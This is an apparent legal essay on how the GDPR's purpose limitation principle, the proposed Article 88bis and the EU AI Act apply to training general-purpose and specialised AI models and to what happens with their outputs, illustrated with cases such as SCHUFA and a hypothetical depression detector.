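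The statement excludes almost no use of the finished model. "Answer questions" covers a child asking about volcanoes and an employer asking whether a named applicant has ever been ill. The model can summarize a novel or an asylum seeker's interview, and the official who reads the interview summary may never open the full transcript. The three verbs also cover generating ideas, answering customers' emails and writing legal contracts, all of which the ICO gives as examples of what one model can support.

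Adding more capabilities to the statement, such as writing code, classifying text and analysing sentiment, would satisfy the CNIL more comfortably but also permit more uses. Because the CNIL favours a complete list, a developer that can foresee many abilities ends up with a wide purpose that fully complies.

### Why training rests on legitimate interest

In its scraping guidelines, the EDPB concludes, much as Ruschemeier does, that consent would "most probably not be an applicable legal basis". Posting something publicly is not consent to scraping, and neither is running a website without a robots.txt file, which owners use to tell crawlers to stay away.

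Private developers usually rely on legitimate interest. Under Opinion 28/2024, a developer first identifies its interest, such as offering a conversational assistant. It then asks whether it needs the personal data or could achieve the same result by less intrusive means, such as synthetic data. Finally, it weighs its interest against those of the people whose data it uses, considering the nature of the data, how they could expect it to be used and how the model might affect them.

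This last step is difficult when the model's use is unknown. A developer can estimate the risk that a model will repeat somebody's telephone number by testing for it, but it can't estimate how often landlords will use the model to reject tenants if it hasn't considered that use. The CNIL recommends that developers consider the risks of known and reasonably possible deployments, even where another company will be in charge of them. Otherwise, the developer weighs a concrete benefit to itself against consequences it hasn't examined.

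For the individual, the change of legal basis reverses the default. Under consent, her silence means no. Under legitimate interest, the developer goes ahead unless she objects. Article 21 of the GDPR lets her object on grounds relating to her particular situation, and the developer can continue if it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override hers. (An objection to direct marketing is absolute, but training a model is not direct marketing.)

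She also has to find out about the processing first. If informing people individually is impossible or disproportionate, the developer can publish a notice instead. In one EDPB example, a public notice is enough for forum posts and social media pages going back 20 years, with no direct identifiers, if the developer also puts suitable safeguards in place. But a developer that takes discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people must tell each of them if it has their names and email addresses. Most people whose text is scraped are in the same position as the forum users, so to find out they would have to visit the website of a company they may never have heard of.

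An objection made after training achieves less than one made before it, because, as the EDPB acknowledges, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Withdrawal of consent can also come too late to undo training, but a person who was asked beforehand could have refused.

When a developer relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis for training, the people whose work it uses get no say in how others use the outputs. A translator might be happy for a model to learn from her published work if the model helps travellers, but not if an agency uses it to replace her. She can object only to the training as a whole, so she can't allow one use and refuse the other.

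### Enforcement against Meta and OpenAI

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The company relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis and let users object. A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction before training began on 27 May.

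The court refused on 23 May. It accepted that training AI was a legitimate interest and that Meta could not do so as effectively with less data. In weighing the interests, it considered it important that Meta would use only public posts and that users could object or make their posts private. The court drew on Opinion 28/2024. Its decision ended the interim proceedings, but a court could reach a different conclusion after a full trial.

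Meta's users had accounts and a form for objecting, and Meta could notify them. A developer that scrapes text from strangers' websites can offer only much weaker versions of these safeguards, so the judgment does not show that all scraping would be lawful.

The Italian data protection authority was stricter with OpenAI. In December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million, partly because OpenAI had processed personal data to train ChatGPT without first identifying a suitable legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. According to press reports, a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Other regulators therefore can't rely much on the case, though they can still require developers to choose a legal basis before they begin training.

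Both of these prominent disputes were about the right to use the data at all. Neither was decided by whether the developer had described its purpose precisely enough, although regulators have written several tests for purpose statements.

### Legitimate interest in the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wanted to settle that argument by legislation. Its November 2025 proposal would add Article 88c to the GDPR, under which a company could rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for developing and operating an AI system or model. The interests of the people concerned could still override the company's. The company would also have to limit the data it used, explain its processing more fully and give people an unconditional right to object.

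Lawyers disagreed about how much this would change. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, and ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the proposed article "clarifies, but it does not transform". In Joint Opinion 2/2026, issued in February, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, favoured the article if legislators added safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026).

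The member states changed their minds more than once. They rejected the article in an April draft, and Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, presented the rejection as final. Reports differ on the next draft, dated 21 May. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) lists the legal basis for AI among the reforms the draft deleted, while Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026) reports new wording suggesting that AI development could rely on legitimate interest. The drafters may have dropped the Commission's article and put softer language elsewhere. By September the Irish presidency of the Council had brought the article back as Article 88bis, and the Council adopted it as part of its negotiating position on 21 October 2026.

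#### What Article 88bis would permit

noyb expects the presumption it sees in Article 88bis to make nearly any use of personal data for AI lawful. The article would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and messages they wrote decades ago. noyb considers the safeguards empty because the Council mainly refers to Article 21 on objections and Article 24 on organisational measures, which apply to such processing anyway.

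Cornelißen reads the same article more narrowly, as permitting processing on the basis of legitimate interest as Article 6 defines it, which includes weighing the two sides' interests. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also reports that Article 6 remains the legal basis and that the right to object survives. Cornelißen adds that the right would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. This would extend the right, because today people cannot use Article 21 against processing based on a contract, for example.

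noyb goes too far in saying that such processing would automatically be lawful. Its own account is less absolute elsewhere, where it says that companies' profits would "typically" prevail. And because Article 88bis concerns only the legal basis, a company that collected private messages to deliver them would still have to show that training a model is compatible with that purpose.

But noyb is right that a presumption would matter. At present the company has to show that its interest is not overridden. If the law presumed this, a regulator or an individual would have to explain why a particular model was an exception, usually without seeing the training data. The reference to Article 21 is also weaker than the Commission's unconditional right to object, because Article 21 lets the company ask for reasons and sometimes refuse. If the legal basis protected people less, they would depend more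 on the purpose statement, which current guidance allows to be very general.

The Council's rules on sensitive data are tighter. Cornelißen reports that training data could contain health data and other special categories only if the company had not set out to collect them. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This last duty would directly restrict what outputs contain, but not how people use them.

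#### Germany's vote and the Parliament's position

Reports conflict on whether Germany supported the Council's position. noyb says that the Council approved the text with German support, and Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, describes Germany as backing a lobbying campaign by technology companies. Rudl, however, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

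Both accounts are probably right, because the vote was on the whole package. A German vote against it is therefore no evidence that Germany opposed Article 88bis. According to noyb's *KI*, published in September, Germany welcomed the AI clause and even wanted to restrict people's rights to information and correction against AI companies. Its reported objections were about trade secrets, which it wanted better protected, and the new cookie rules, whose economic effects it wanted assessed. Austria had similar priorities. In APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026), it rejected an earlier compromise as too timid and asked for easier use of non-personal product data for AI.

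The European Parliament still has no position, so it cannot begin negotiations with the Council. In June, a joint draft from the Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees largely kept the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But in early October, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that the political camps disagreed widely.

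### Is building a general-purpose model a purpose in itself?

Many developers would say that training a general-purpose model is a specific enough purpose. On this view, training uses the scraped text only to adjust the model's weights. Whatever a customer does later is separate processing by a separate controller, who has to state its own purpose. A developer asked to predict those uses would be guessing, and a long list of guesses would inform people less than a plain statement that the model is meant to be general.

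The ICO's division into stages supports part of this argument because it makes developing a model a separate purpose from any application. In its advice on models with undecided uses, the EDPB also assumes that a developer can have a legitimate interest before anyone has chosen an application.

The main objection is that such a purpose cannot limit anything. A controller may use only the data that its purpose requires, but a model that is supposed to do everything can benefit from any text, so nobody could say that a page was irrelevant. "Developing a general-purpose model" also names an activity without explaining what it is for, much like "future research", which the Article 29 Working Party rejected as too vague.

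The developers are right that they cannot answer for every later use, but they should still describe what they know. The CNIL's test is a sensible minimum because it gives people some idea of the system and lets a regulator notice if the developer uses the data to build something else. The CNIL's recommendations on risky capabilities, excluded functions and conditions of use would be better if they were compulsory. A developer may not know these things when it begins scraping, but it knows them by the time it releases a model and could publish them then.

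If customers' uses are separate, however, the developer's purpose does not bind the customer, which makes it harder to use purpose limitation to control outputs. The CNIL tells developers to remind users that they must define their own purpose as precisely as possible, but this duty applies only where the user processes personal data.

The developer's statement that its model can "answer questions, summarise and translate" covers very different uses. A language school could summarise newspaper articles for its students, a letting agency could summarise applicants' online posts and reject those who complain about landlords, and a fraudster could translate a fake investment brochure. Under the GDPR, the agency needs a purpose and a legal basis because it processes the applicants' data, but the fraudster doesn't have to state a purpose because the brochure contains no personal data, even though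 the fraud breaks the criminal law. To distinguish these uses, the developer would have to describe who may use the output, on whom and with what consequence, which none of the regulators' tests requires.

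## What remains of the limit in a model and its outputs

A developer's stated purpose limits how it may use its training data. Whether that limit still applies after training depends on whether anyone can extract personal data from the model. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier imagine medical researchers who use the voices of volunteer psychiatric patients to train a model that detects depression. A company that builds software for evaluating job interviews then obtains the model. The GDPR covers the patients' recordings and the job applicants' results, but it may not cover the model itself.

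| Stage | Does purpose limitation apply? | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| The patients' recordings, including the work of anonymising them | Yes | The researchers' hospital |
| A model from which someone could obtain patients' data | Yes | The hospital and any other controller that uses the model |
| An anonymous model | No | Nobody |
| A score or description of an applicant | Yes, with a new purpose | Whoever decides why and how to produce or use it |
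| An output that relates to nobody | No | Nobody |

Purpose limitation is a legal duty in the cases marked "yes" in the table. In the other cases it is only an analogy, and a limit has to come from another law, a contract or a new rule such as the one Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued that large language models contain no personal data, because they store fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. But that December the EDPB said in Opinion 28/2024 that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so authorities have to examine each model.

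A model built to supply personal data about people in its training set is never anonymous. One of the EDPB's examples is a model that answers questions about a named person with details from its training data. Any other model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could either extract training data about a person directly from the model or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. This must be true for every person in the training data, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

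A filter that stops a chatbot from repeating telephone numbers works only against people who query the chatbot, because someone who has the weights can run the model without it. The EDPB therefore accepts that a model available only to a company's employees may need less testing than one that anybody can download. It also wants evidence about how the developer chose its sources, removed personal data and trained the model. Tests should cover known attacks, such as membership inference, which reveals whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attack tested. A developer that cannot document its claim that a model is anonymous may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

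The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out a more detailed method. They are a draft, on which the consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to the Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2026), the Berlin authority that led the drafting. Data that meet three criteria are anonymous:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to one person.
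- **No Linkage:** nobody can match the data to other information about the same person.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data.

If the data fail a criterion, the assessor has to investigate further, but they may still be anonymous.

Models rarely contain separate records, so the last criterion matters most for them. The EDPB suggests testing it by anonymising the original data twice, once with John Smith's data and once without. If both results support the same conclusion about him, the conclusion comes from general knowledge about people like him. If only the result that included his data supports it, that result relates to him. For a model, training would take the place of anonymisation, so a developer would have to train the model again without John Smith's data. That is feasible for a small classifier, but the developer of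 a large language model could only estimate the result.

A depression detector could pass this test. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank's anonymised loan records show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay. The bank applies this pattern to an applicant who was not in the records. Its prediction is personal data about her, but the records can remain anonymous. By the same reasoning, a model that detects depression in other people may contain no personal data about the patients whose data trained it. The GDPR's definition of anonymity protects the people in the training data but does not cover what the model can reveal about anyone else.

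#### Anonymous for whom?

The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, an EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The CJEU accepted that such comments might be anonymous for the recipient. But the agency still had to tell these people that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the agency when it collected them. A hospital that plans to share coded recordings with a model developer would likewise have to tell its patients.

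The EDPB's draft limits how far a company can rely on this. If the company is likely to pass the data to someone who can identify people, the data are personal for the company too. A contract that forbids identification is not enough, because the parties can change or ignore it. A developer that publishes its weights therefore has to consider what a wide range of strangers could do with them.

Anonymity can also be temporary. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, and says anonymous data become personal again once identification is no longer very unlikely. Purpose limitation could then apply to a model that was previously exempt, though a developer that had published the weights could not recall every copy.

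Anonymising personal data is itself processing, so it needs a legal basis. The controller must also tell people clearly that it will turn their data into anonymous data outside the GDPR. This may be the last point at which the declared purpose protects the patients. Anonymising their recordings protects their identities but also ends their legal control over what others do with the result.

### When the training was unlawful

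An authority that finds a developer trained a model unlawfully can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order it to delete some or all of the training data. The authority can also order the developer to delete the model if that would be proportionate. The effect on later uses depends on whether the model still contains personal data and who is using it. The EDPB describes three scenarios in Opinion 28/2024.

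In the first scenario, a developer deploys a model that it trained unlawfully and that contains personal data. Authorities must decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the deployment unlawful too. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training can count against it when an authority weighs the developer's interests against those of the people whose data is involved.

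In the second scenario, a different company deploys a model containing personal data. Each controller is responsible for its own processing, so the interview company could not simply blame the hospital and would have to check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. Riskier uses call for a more thorough check. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that their systems comply with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this declaration as conclusive because providers write it themselves.

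In the third scenario, the developer trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not affect later use. If the company deploying it processes new personal data, such as interview recordings, that processing must itself be lawful.

This last rule encourages developers to remove personal data from their models, but it may also let them keep the benefit of unlawful training. Authorities can still penalise developers for that training, and developers have to prove that their models are anonymous. The EDPB does not say whether an authority could order the deletion of a model that no longer contains personal data.

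The scenarios concern training without a legal basis. The EDPB did not analyse the compatibility test in this opinion, so it did not directly address a developer that had a legal basis but trained the model for an incompatible purpose.

### Outputs that relate to a person

Purpose limitation applies to an output about an identifiable person even if the model that produced it was anonymous. But as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out, the purpose for which the training data were collected no longer applies if anonymisation has broken the connection. The interview company would have to justify its use of each applicant's voice, but it would not have to explain why a model made for psychiatric care is now screening applicants.

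If a model repeats personal data from its training set, however, the original purpose still limits what the developer may do with those data, because they have never been anonymous. For example, a developer may have collected a forum post to teach a model how people write, and the chatbot may then give the author's address to a stranger. Disclosing the address is hard to reconcile with that purpose.

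Chatbots also produce false personal data. When a man asked ChatGPT about himself, the answer contained a false claim that he had murdered two of his sons, mixed with correct details about his home town and children. In March 2025 noyb complained about the answer to the Norwegian data protection authority. The EDPB had already accepted that personal data from a model can be inaccurate because the model infers them statistically.

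The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate in relation to their purpose, so the purpose affects how serious an error is. In a 2024 consultation, the ICO said that a model used only for creative writing does not need to be as accurate as one that people use as a source of information. An invented crime may mislead nobody in an obvious satire, but in a background check it could lose someone a job, and a general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes would do little to prevent that.

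An output can relate to someone without describing her. Under the draft anonymisation guidelines, information may relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. The EDPB gives the example of a car's service record, which is mainly about the car. If a garage uses it to judge how productive a mechanic is, it also relates to the mechanic. Similarly, a model might write a report on flood damage in a street without mentioning any residents. If an insurer uses the report to raise one homeowner's premium, the report relates to her.

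This comes close to regulating an output by its context of use, but it works only if the use affects an identifiable person. The fraudster's investment brochure, which mentions nobody, remains outside the GDPR.

### Who is responsible for a copied output

Suppose a purchasing manager asks a chatbot about the director of a possible supplier and pastes the answer into her company's files. The company becomes the controller for that copy, because it decides why to keep it and what to do with it. On the reasoning of *NTH Haustechnik*, the company is collecting the director's data anew and needs its own purpose and legal basis. It would normally have to inform the director as well, but the manager is unlikely to think of that.

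The chatbot's provider does not become responsible for the company's files merely because its model wrote the answer. If it only handles data on the company's instructions, it is a processor, which has fewer duties of its own. It remains the controller for anything it does for its own purposes, such as keeping the conversation to improve its product. A manager who uses her employer's chatbot to look into a former partner may become the controller herself, since she is no longer acting for the company.

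The household exemption lets someone ask a chatbot how to reply to her brother's angry message without giving him a privacy notice. It does not cover a self-employed person who uses the same chatbot to assess a client.

Publishing an output also takes it outside the exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the CJEU held that a parish volunteer's web pages about her colleagues were not a household activity, because they made personal data available to an indefinite number of people. A user who posts a chatbot's description of a neighbour on a public website would therefore be a controller. If she sends it only to her sister, the neighbour probably can't rely on purpose limitation against her, even if the description is false. He would need another law, such as defamation.

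### SCHUFA: how the recipient's use changes the law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A contract, a law or the person's explicit consent can justify an exception. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the CJEU considered whether a company makes such a decision if it only produces a score and leaves its customer to decide what to do with it.

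SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Thomas Helbing describes a consumer who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score and asked the agency to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase data. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, arguing that the lenders made the decisions. The dispute reached the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the CJEU.

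The CJEU held in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on this factual finding. If the bank had treated the score as one minor factor among many, producing it might not have counted as an automated decision.

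The Court also wanted to prevent companies from avoiding Article 22 by dividing the work between them. According to Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, the agency would otherwise have had no duty to explain its logic, and the bank would generally have lacked the information it needed to fulfil its own duty to do so.

Michalsons reports that the CJEU seriously doubted that German law provided a valid exception but left the question to the Wiesbaden court. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the CJEU considered what people can learn about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the assessment had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.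 A company that claims this information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

*SCHUFA* is the clearest example of an output's legal status depending on what its recipient does with it. If the interview company sends employers a score and they reject nearly everyone below a certain number, the company is probably making automated decisions itself. It cannot avoid this by calling its product advice. But it may not know how strongly employers rely on the score unless it asks, so a sensible contract would require them to tell it.

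The ruling does not cover a company that only sells a model. SCHUFA had calculated a score about a particular person, whereas a hospital that sells the weights of a depression detector has not calculated anything about the applicants. The employer does that when it runs the model, so Article 22 can apply to the employer but does not stop the hospital from selling the model.

### Purpose limitation for models

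Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would regulate that sale. They want the law to attach a purpose to the model itself, even if it contains no personal data. In the version of their example in their academic paper, an insurer uses the depression detector on recordings from its telephone hotline to estimate applicants' risk. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules:

- Organisations may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected.
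- Anyone who trains a model on a dataset, even an anonymous one, must prove why the data were originally collected and must keep the training and use of the model within those purposes.

Without the second rule, the hospital could give the insurer the anonymised recordings instead of the model, and the insurer could train its own model on them.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the existing law protects the wrong group. Patients have some control over their own data, but the model can reveal something about people who never took part in the study and had no say in whether the patients donated their recordings. They also regard possession of such a model as a form of power, which the law should control before the owner uses the model on anybody. They add that patients may stop volunteering for research if insurers can use the results against others.

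The legal gap is somewhat smaller than Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example suggests. An estimate that an applicant is depressed is health data, so an employer or insurer needs both a legal basis and an exception under Article 9. Consent will seldom be valid in hiring. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that the GDPR applies when someone uses the model on an applicant, but they doubt that it protects her in practice. An insurer can reject people who refuse to consent. It can also build the detector into a larger risk model that never displays or stores a diagnosis, so the applicant may see no reason to complain. This is their strongest argument for acting before the model is used.

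#### What a developer would have to do

Before training, the developer would declare the model's purpose and check that it fits the purpose of the training data. The developer would also assess how others might use the model, including in unintended ways. The hospital could declare "medical care" as its purpose, but it would still have to consider how insurers and employers might use the model.

If the assessment found a high-risk secondary use, the developer would have to enter the model in a public register. This would apply to models usable for the sensitive purposes listed in the AI Act, such as hiring, and to models that could affect very large numbers of people. Anyone who wanted to publish a registered model's weights would first need an authority's permission. The authority could instead require hosted access, where the developer keeps the weights and lets approved users query the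 model.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest that the European Commission's AI Office could supervise the system, using the database that the AI Act already provides for. The office would check whether later uses were compatible with the registered purpose. According to the announcement of their June 2025 talk in Oxford, they were still developing the criteria for deciding which models to register, monitor or restrict.

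They are less clear about how closely purposes must match. Their first rule allows only the original purposes, but elsewhere they accept compatible ones. They criticise the test in Article 6(4) because companies apply it to themselves and its criteria are vague, but they offer no new criteria. Uses in insurance and hiring would fail on any reading, since patients who volunteer for medical research do not expect them. A harder case would be a crisis hotline that wanted to use the detector to answer the most urgent calls first. The hotline might count as medical care, but the patients agreed to help improve diagnosis in a clinic.

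Under the GDPR, a controller could settle such a case by asking for new consent. If the hospital has anonymised the recordings, it can no longer ask the patients. Unlisted uses would then be forbidden unless the authority found them compatible, so it would be deciding on behalf of people it could not consult.

#### Does the proposal work for general-purpose models?

The patients gave their recordings for a single purpose, but the text used to train a general-purpose model comes from millions of people who wrote it for different reasons, such as sharing a recipe or asking a forum for advice about a divorce. Almost none of them wrote it so that a company could train a model. Even businesses that hold their own customers' data rarely collected it for machine learning, as Funta and Kohlenz observe.

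A strict version of the first rule prohibits most general-purpose models. If the rule lets developers declare "general assistance" as a compatible purpose, it permits nearly every use, as a broad purpose statement does at the training stage.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier respond mainly with procedures. They want powerful open models on the register and would let the authority require hosted access, so that the developer could admit only certain users and applications. Under their proposal, a developer could still publish a model, but everyone who used it would have to keep to its declared purpose. These procedures would give regulators a useful overview and some control over access, but they don't specify what purpose a general-purpose model should have. Without one, the authority has nothing to compare a new use with.

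#### Cost, enforcement and innovation

The register was meant to spare less risky models, but a general-purpose model can screen job applications even if nobody designed it to, and so can most versions adapted from it. On a literal reading, a student who adjusts an open model to write poetry might have to register the result. Developers would also have to trace the purposes of datasets that have been shared many times, sometimes without records.

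Mozilla (2022) made a related objection during the AI Act negotiations, warning that placing the full burden of compliance on those who publish open-source general-purpose models could stifle research and later innovation. It wanted companies along the supply chain to share responsibility. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier do divide responsibility, since they impose duties on those who reuse a model as well as on those who train it. They would also leave research projects free until the model exists. Even so, assessing every use that a stranger might think of would remain a burden.

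Enforcement would be difficult for some of the reasons they criticise the GDPR. The developer would still carry out the first assessment, and could overlook risky uses to avoid the register. An authority could inspect a hosted service and its customer list, but it would have much more trouble detecting an insurer that had downloaded a model and built it into an internal system. Requiring permission before publication is therefore the most valuable part of the proposal, because it applies while someone can still control the weights.

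A researcher at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded that purpose limitation does not obstruct innovation, because companies can adapt its requirements to their own projects and risks. That finding concerns the existing principle, whose flexibility comes largely from the compatibility test. A rule that confined a model to its original purpose would be much less flexible and could prevent useful applications such as the crisis hotline.

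The proposal is most convincing for models like the depression detector, because the people who supplied the data were told what it was for, the model does one thing, and the harmful uses are easy to name. A legislature could start with models trained on patients' data and require anyone who acquires one to use it only for medical purposes, without first having to define the purpose of a chatbot.

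## Product rules and licences that limit use

The EU already regulates particular uses of AI, whether or not they involve personal data, so a law that confined certain models to medical use would have some precedent. The AI Act regulates AI systems as products, and its strictest duties depend on what a system is for. Developers add contractual limits through model licences and terms of service. Both the Act and these contracts are only analogies to purpose limitation.

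### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The AI Act places most duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity.

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", including its context and conditions. The instructions, sales materials and technical documentation all count as evidence. If a company calls its software a writing aid in the manual but advertises it to recruiters as a way to rank applicants, ranking applicants is an intended purpose too.

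Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a teacher might grade essays by the number of errors a grammar checker finds. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse and warn deployers about them.

A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its intended purpose appears in Annex III. That list includes choosing job applicants, grading students and assessing creditworthiness. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, design it for human oversight and assess whether it complies before selling it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and have a competent person oversee the system. All these duties apply to software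 that ranks cover letters for an employer, but hardly any apply to software that helps an applicant polish hers.

Any list of high-risk uses has gaps, and Annex III of the AI Act does not mention private landlords choosing tenants. The letting agency that rejects applicants because of an AI summary of their posts must comply with the GDPR, but it has no high-risk duties under the AI Act unless the software also assesses applicants' creditworthiness.

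### When a customer becomes the provider

The intended purpose of a general-purpose chatbot is harder to define. DLA Piper (2026) sets out the argument that the user defines it, because only the user decides what to do with the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the provider much more responsibility. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

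The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and a court might give more weight to the words "intended by the provider". But the guidelines would correct a weakness of purpose limitation under the GDPR, where a vague purpose gives a company more freedom until a regulator objects. The draft gives companies a reason to be specific, because a vague purpose brings more duties.

Under Article 25, a customer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant Copilot, and somebody at a company does so anyway. The company might then be the provider of a high-risk system without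 realising it, which Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls a "massive time bomb".

The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system. It must normally give the new provider documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Excluding high-risk uses therefore keeps a developer's product out of the high-risk category and frees the developer from helping customers who ignore the exclusion. An employer that ignored it would have to document and assess a model it cannot inspect, so in practice it would probably have to stop the high-risk use.

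### Outputs used in the EU

Article 2 extends the AI Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses their system's output in the EU. If a firm in Toronto ranks job applicants with its own software and emails the ranking to an employer in Dublin, the Act applies to the firm even if it has no office in Europe. According to Recital 22, this prevents companies from avoiding the law by sending work abroad. But the recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, so a firm that never expected its ranking to reach Dublin could argue that it is exempt.

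Even here, the duties fall on those who supply or operate the system. Someone who receives a generated text and acts on it is usually neither a provider nor a deployer. Article 50 comes closer to limiting outputs, because a deployer's duty depends on how it uses the text. A deployer that uses AI-generated text in an internal memo doesn't have to label it, but one that publishes the same text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

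The AI Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to their outputs.

### The banned uses

Article 5 of the AI Act originally banned eight practices, including social scoring, predicting crimes solely from people's profiles, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Several bans depend on context. The ban on emotion recognition at work, for example, does not stop a film studio from using similar software to test how volunteers react to a trailer, though the Act's other rules and the GDPR still apply.

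Two further bans have applied since 2 December 2026. One concerns child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant. The other covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This makes GDPR-style consent a condition in a product law. The consent must cover the generation itself, so someone who agreed to a swimwear shoot has not agreed to a fake nude made from the photos.

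The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain the limits of the bans it introduced. A provider breaks the rules if it intends its system to make the banned material, or if that material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training the model to refuse. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to make that material, so an accidental image does not count. The ban on intimate material excludes cartoonish images, and changing the background of an existing intimate photo does not count as manipulation. A provider that intends its system to create intimate images with consent must include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

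The ban on intimate material has two gaps as a limit on outputs. It covers making a picture but not what people later do with it, and the restriction on use applies only to deployers. A man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour for his own amusement is acting privately, so he is not a deployer. The neighbour would have to rely on criminal law or her rights to her own image, which the Regulation leaves intact.

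### Why general-purpose models have separate rules

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI systems by the risk of their intended use. This worked for systems with a specific use, such as sorting CVs, but a general-purpose model has no particular use until somebody builds a product with it or asks it for something. The Council and Parliament added a chapter on these models. According to the European Parliament's research service, the resulting Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

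Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document how their models work, publish a summary of the training content, and tell companies that build on the models what the models can and cannot do. The documentation must include any acceptable-use policy, but the Act does not specify which uses the policy should forbid. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, including by evaluating their models and reporting incidents, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These duties apply regardless of how customers use the model.

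Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides companies into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and builds on principles that include control and foreseeability. But a system may be used in a way that nobody foresaw. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that intended purpose is harder to identify for general-purpose systems and for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. For example, an agent told to clear a manager's inbox might reject a job application.

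The 2026 amendments also postponed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were not ready. European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published the first harmonised standard only in October 2026.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency |
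| 2 December 2026 | Bans on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material |
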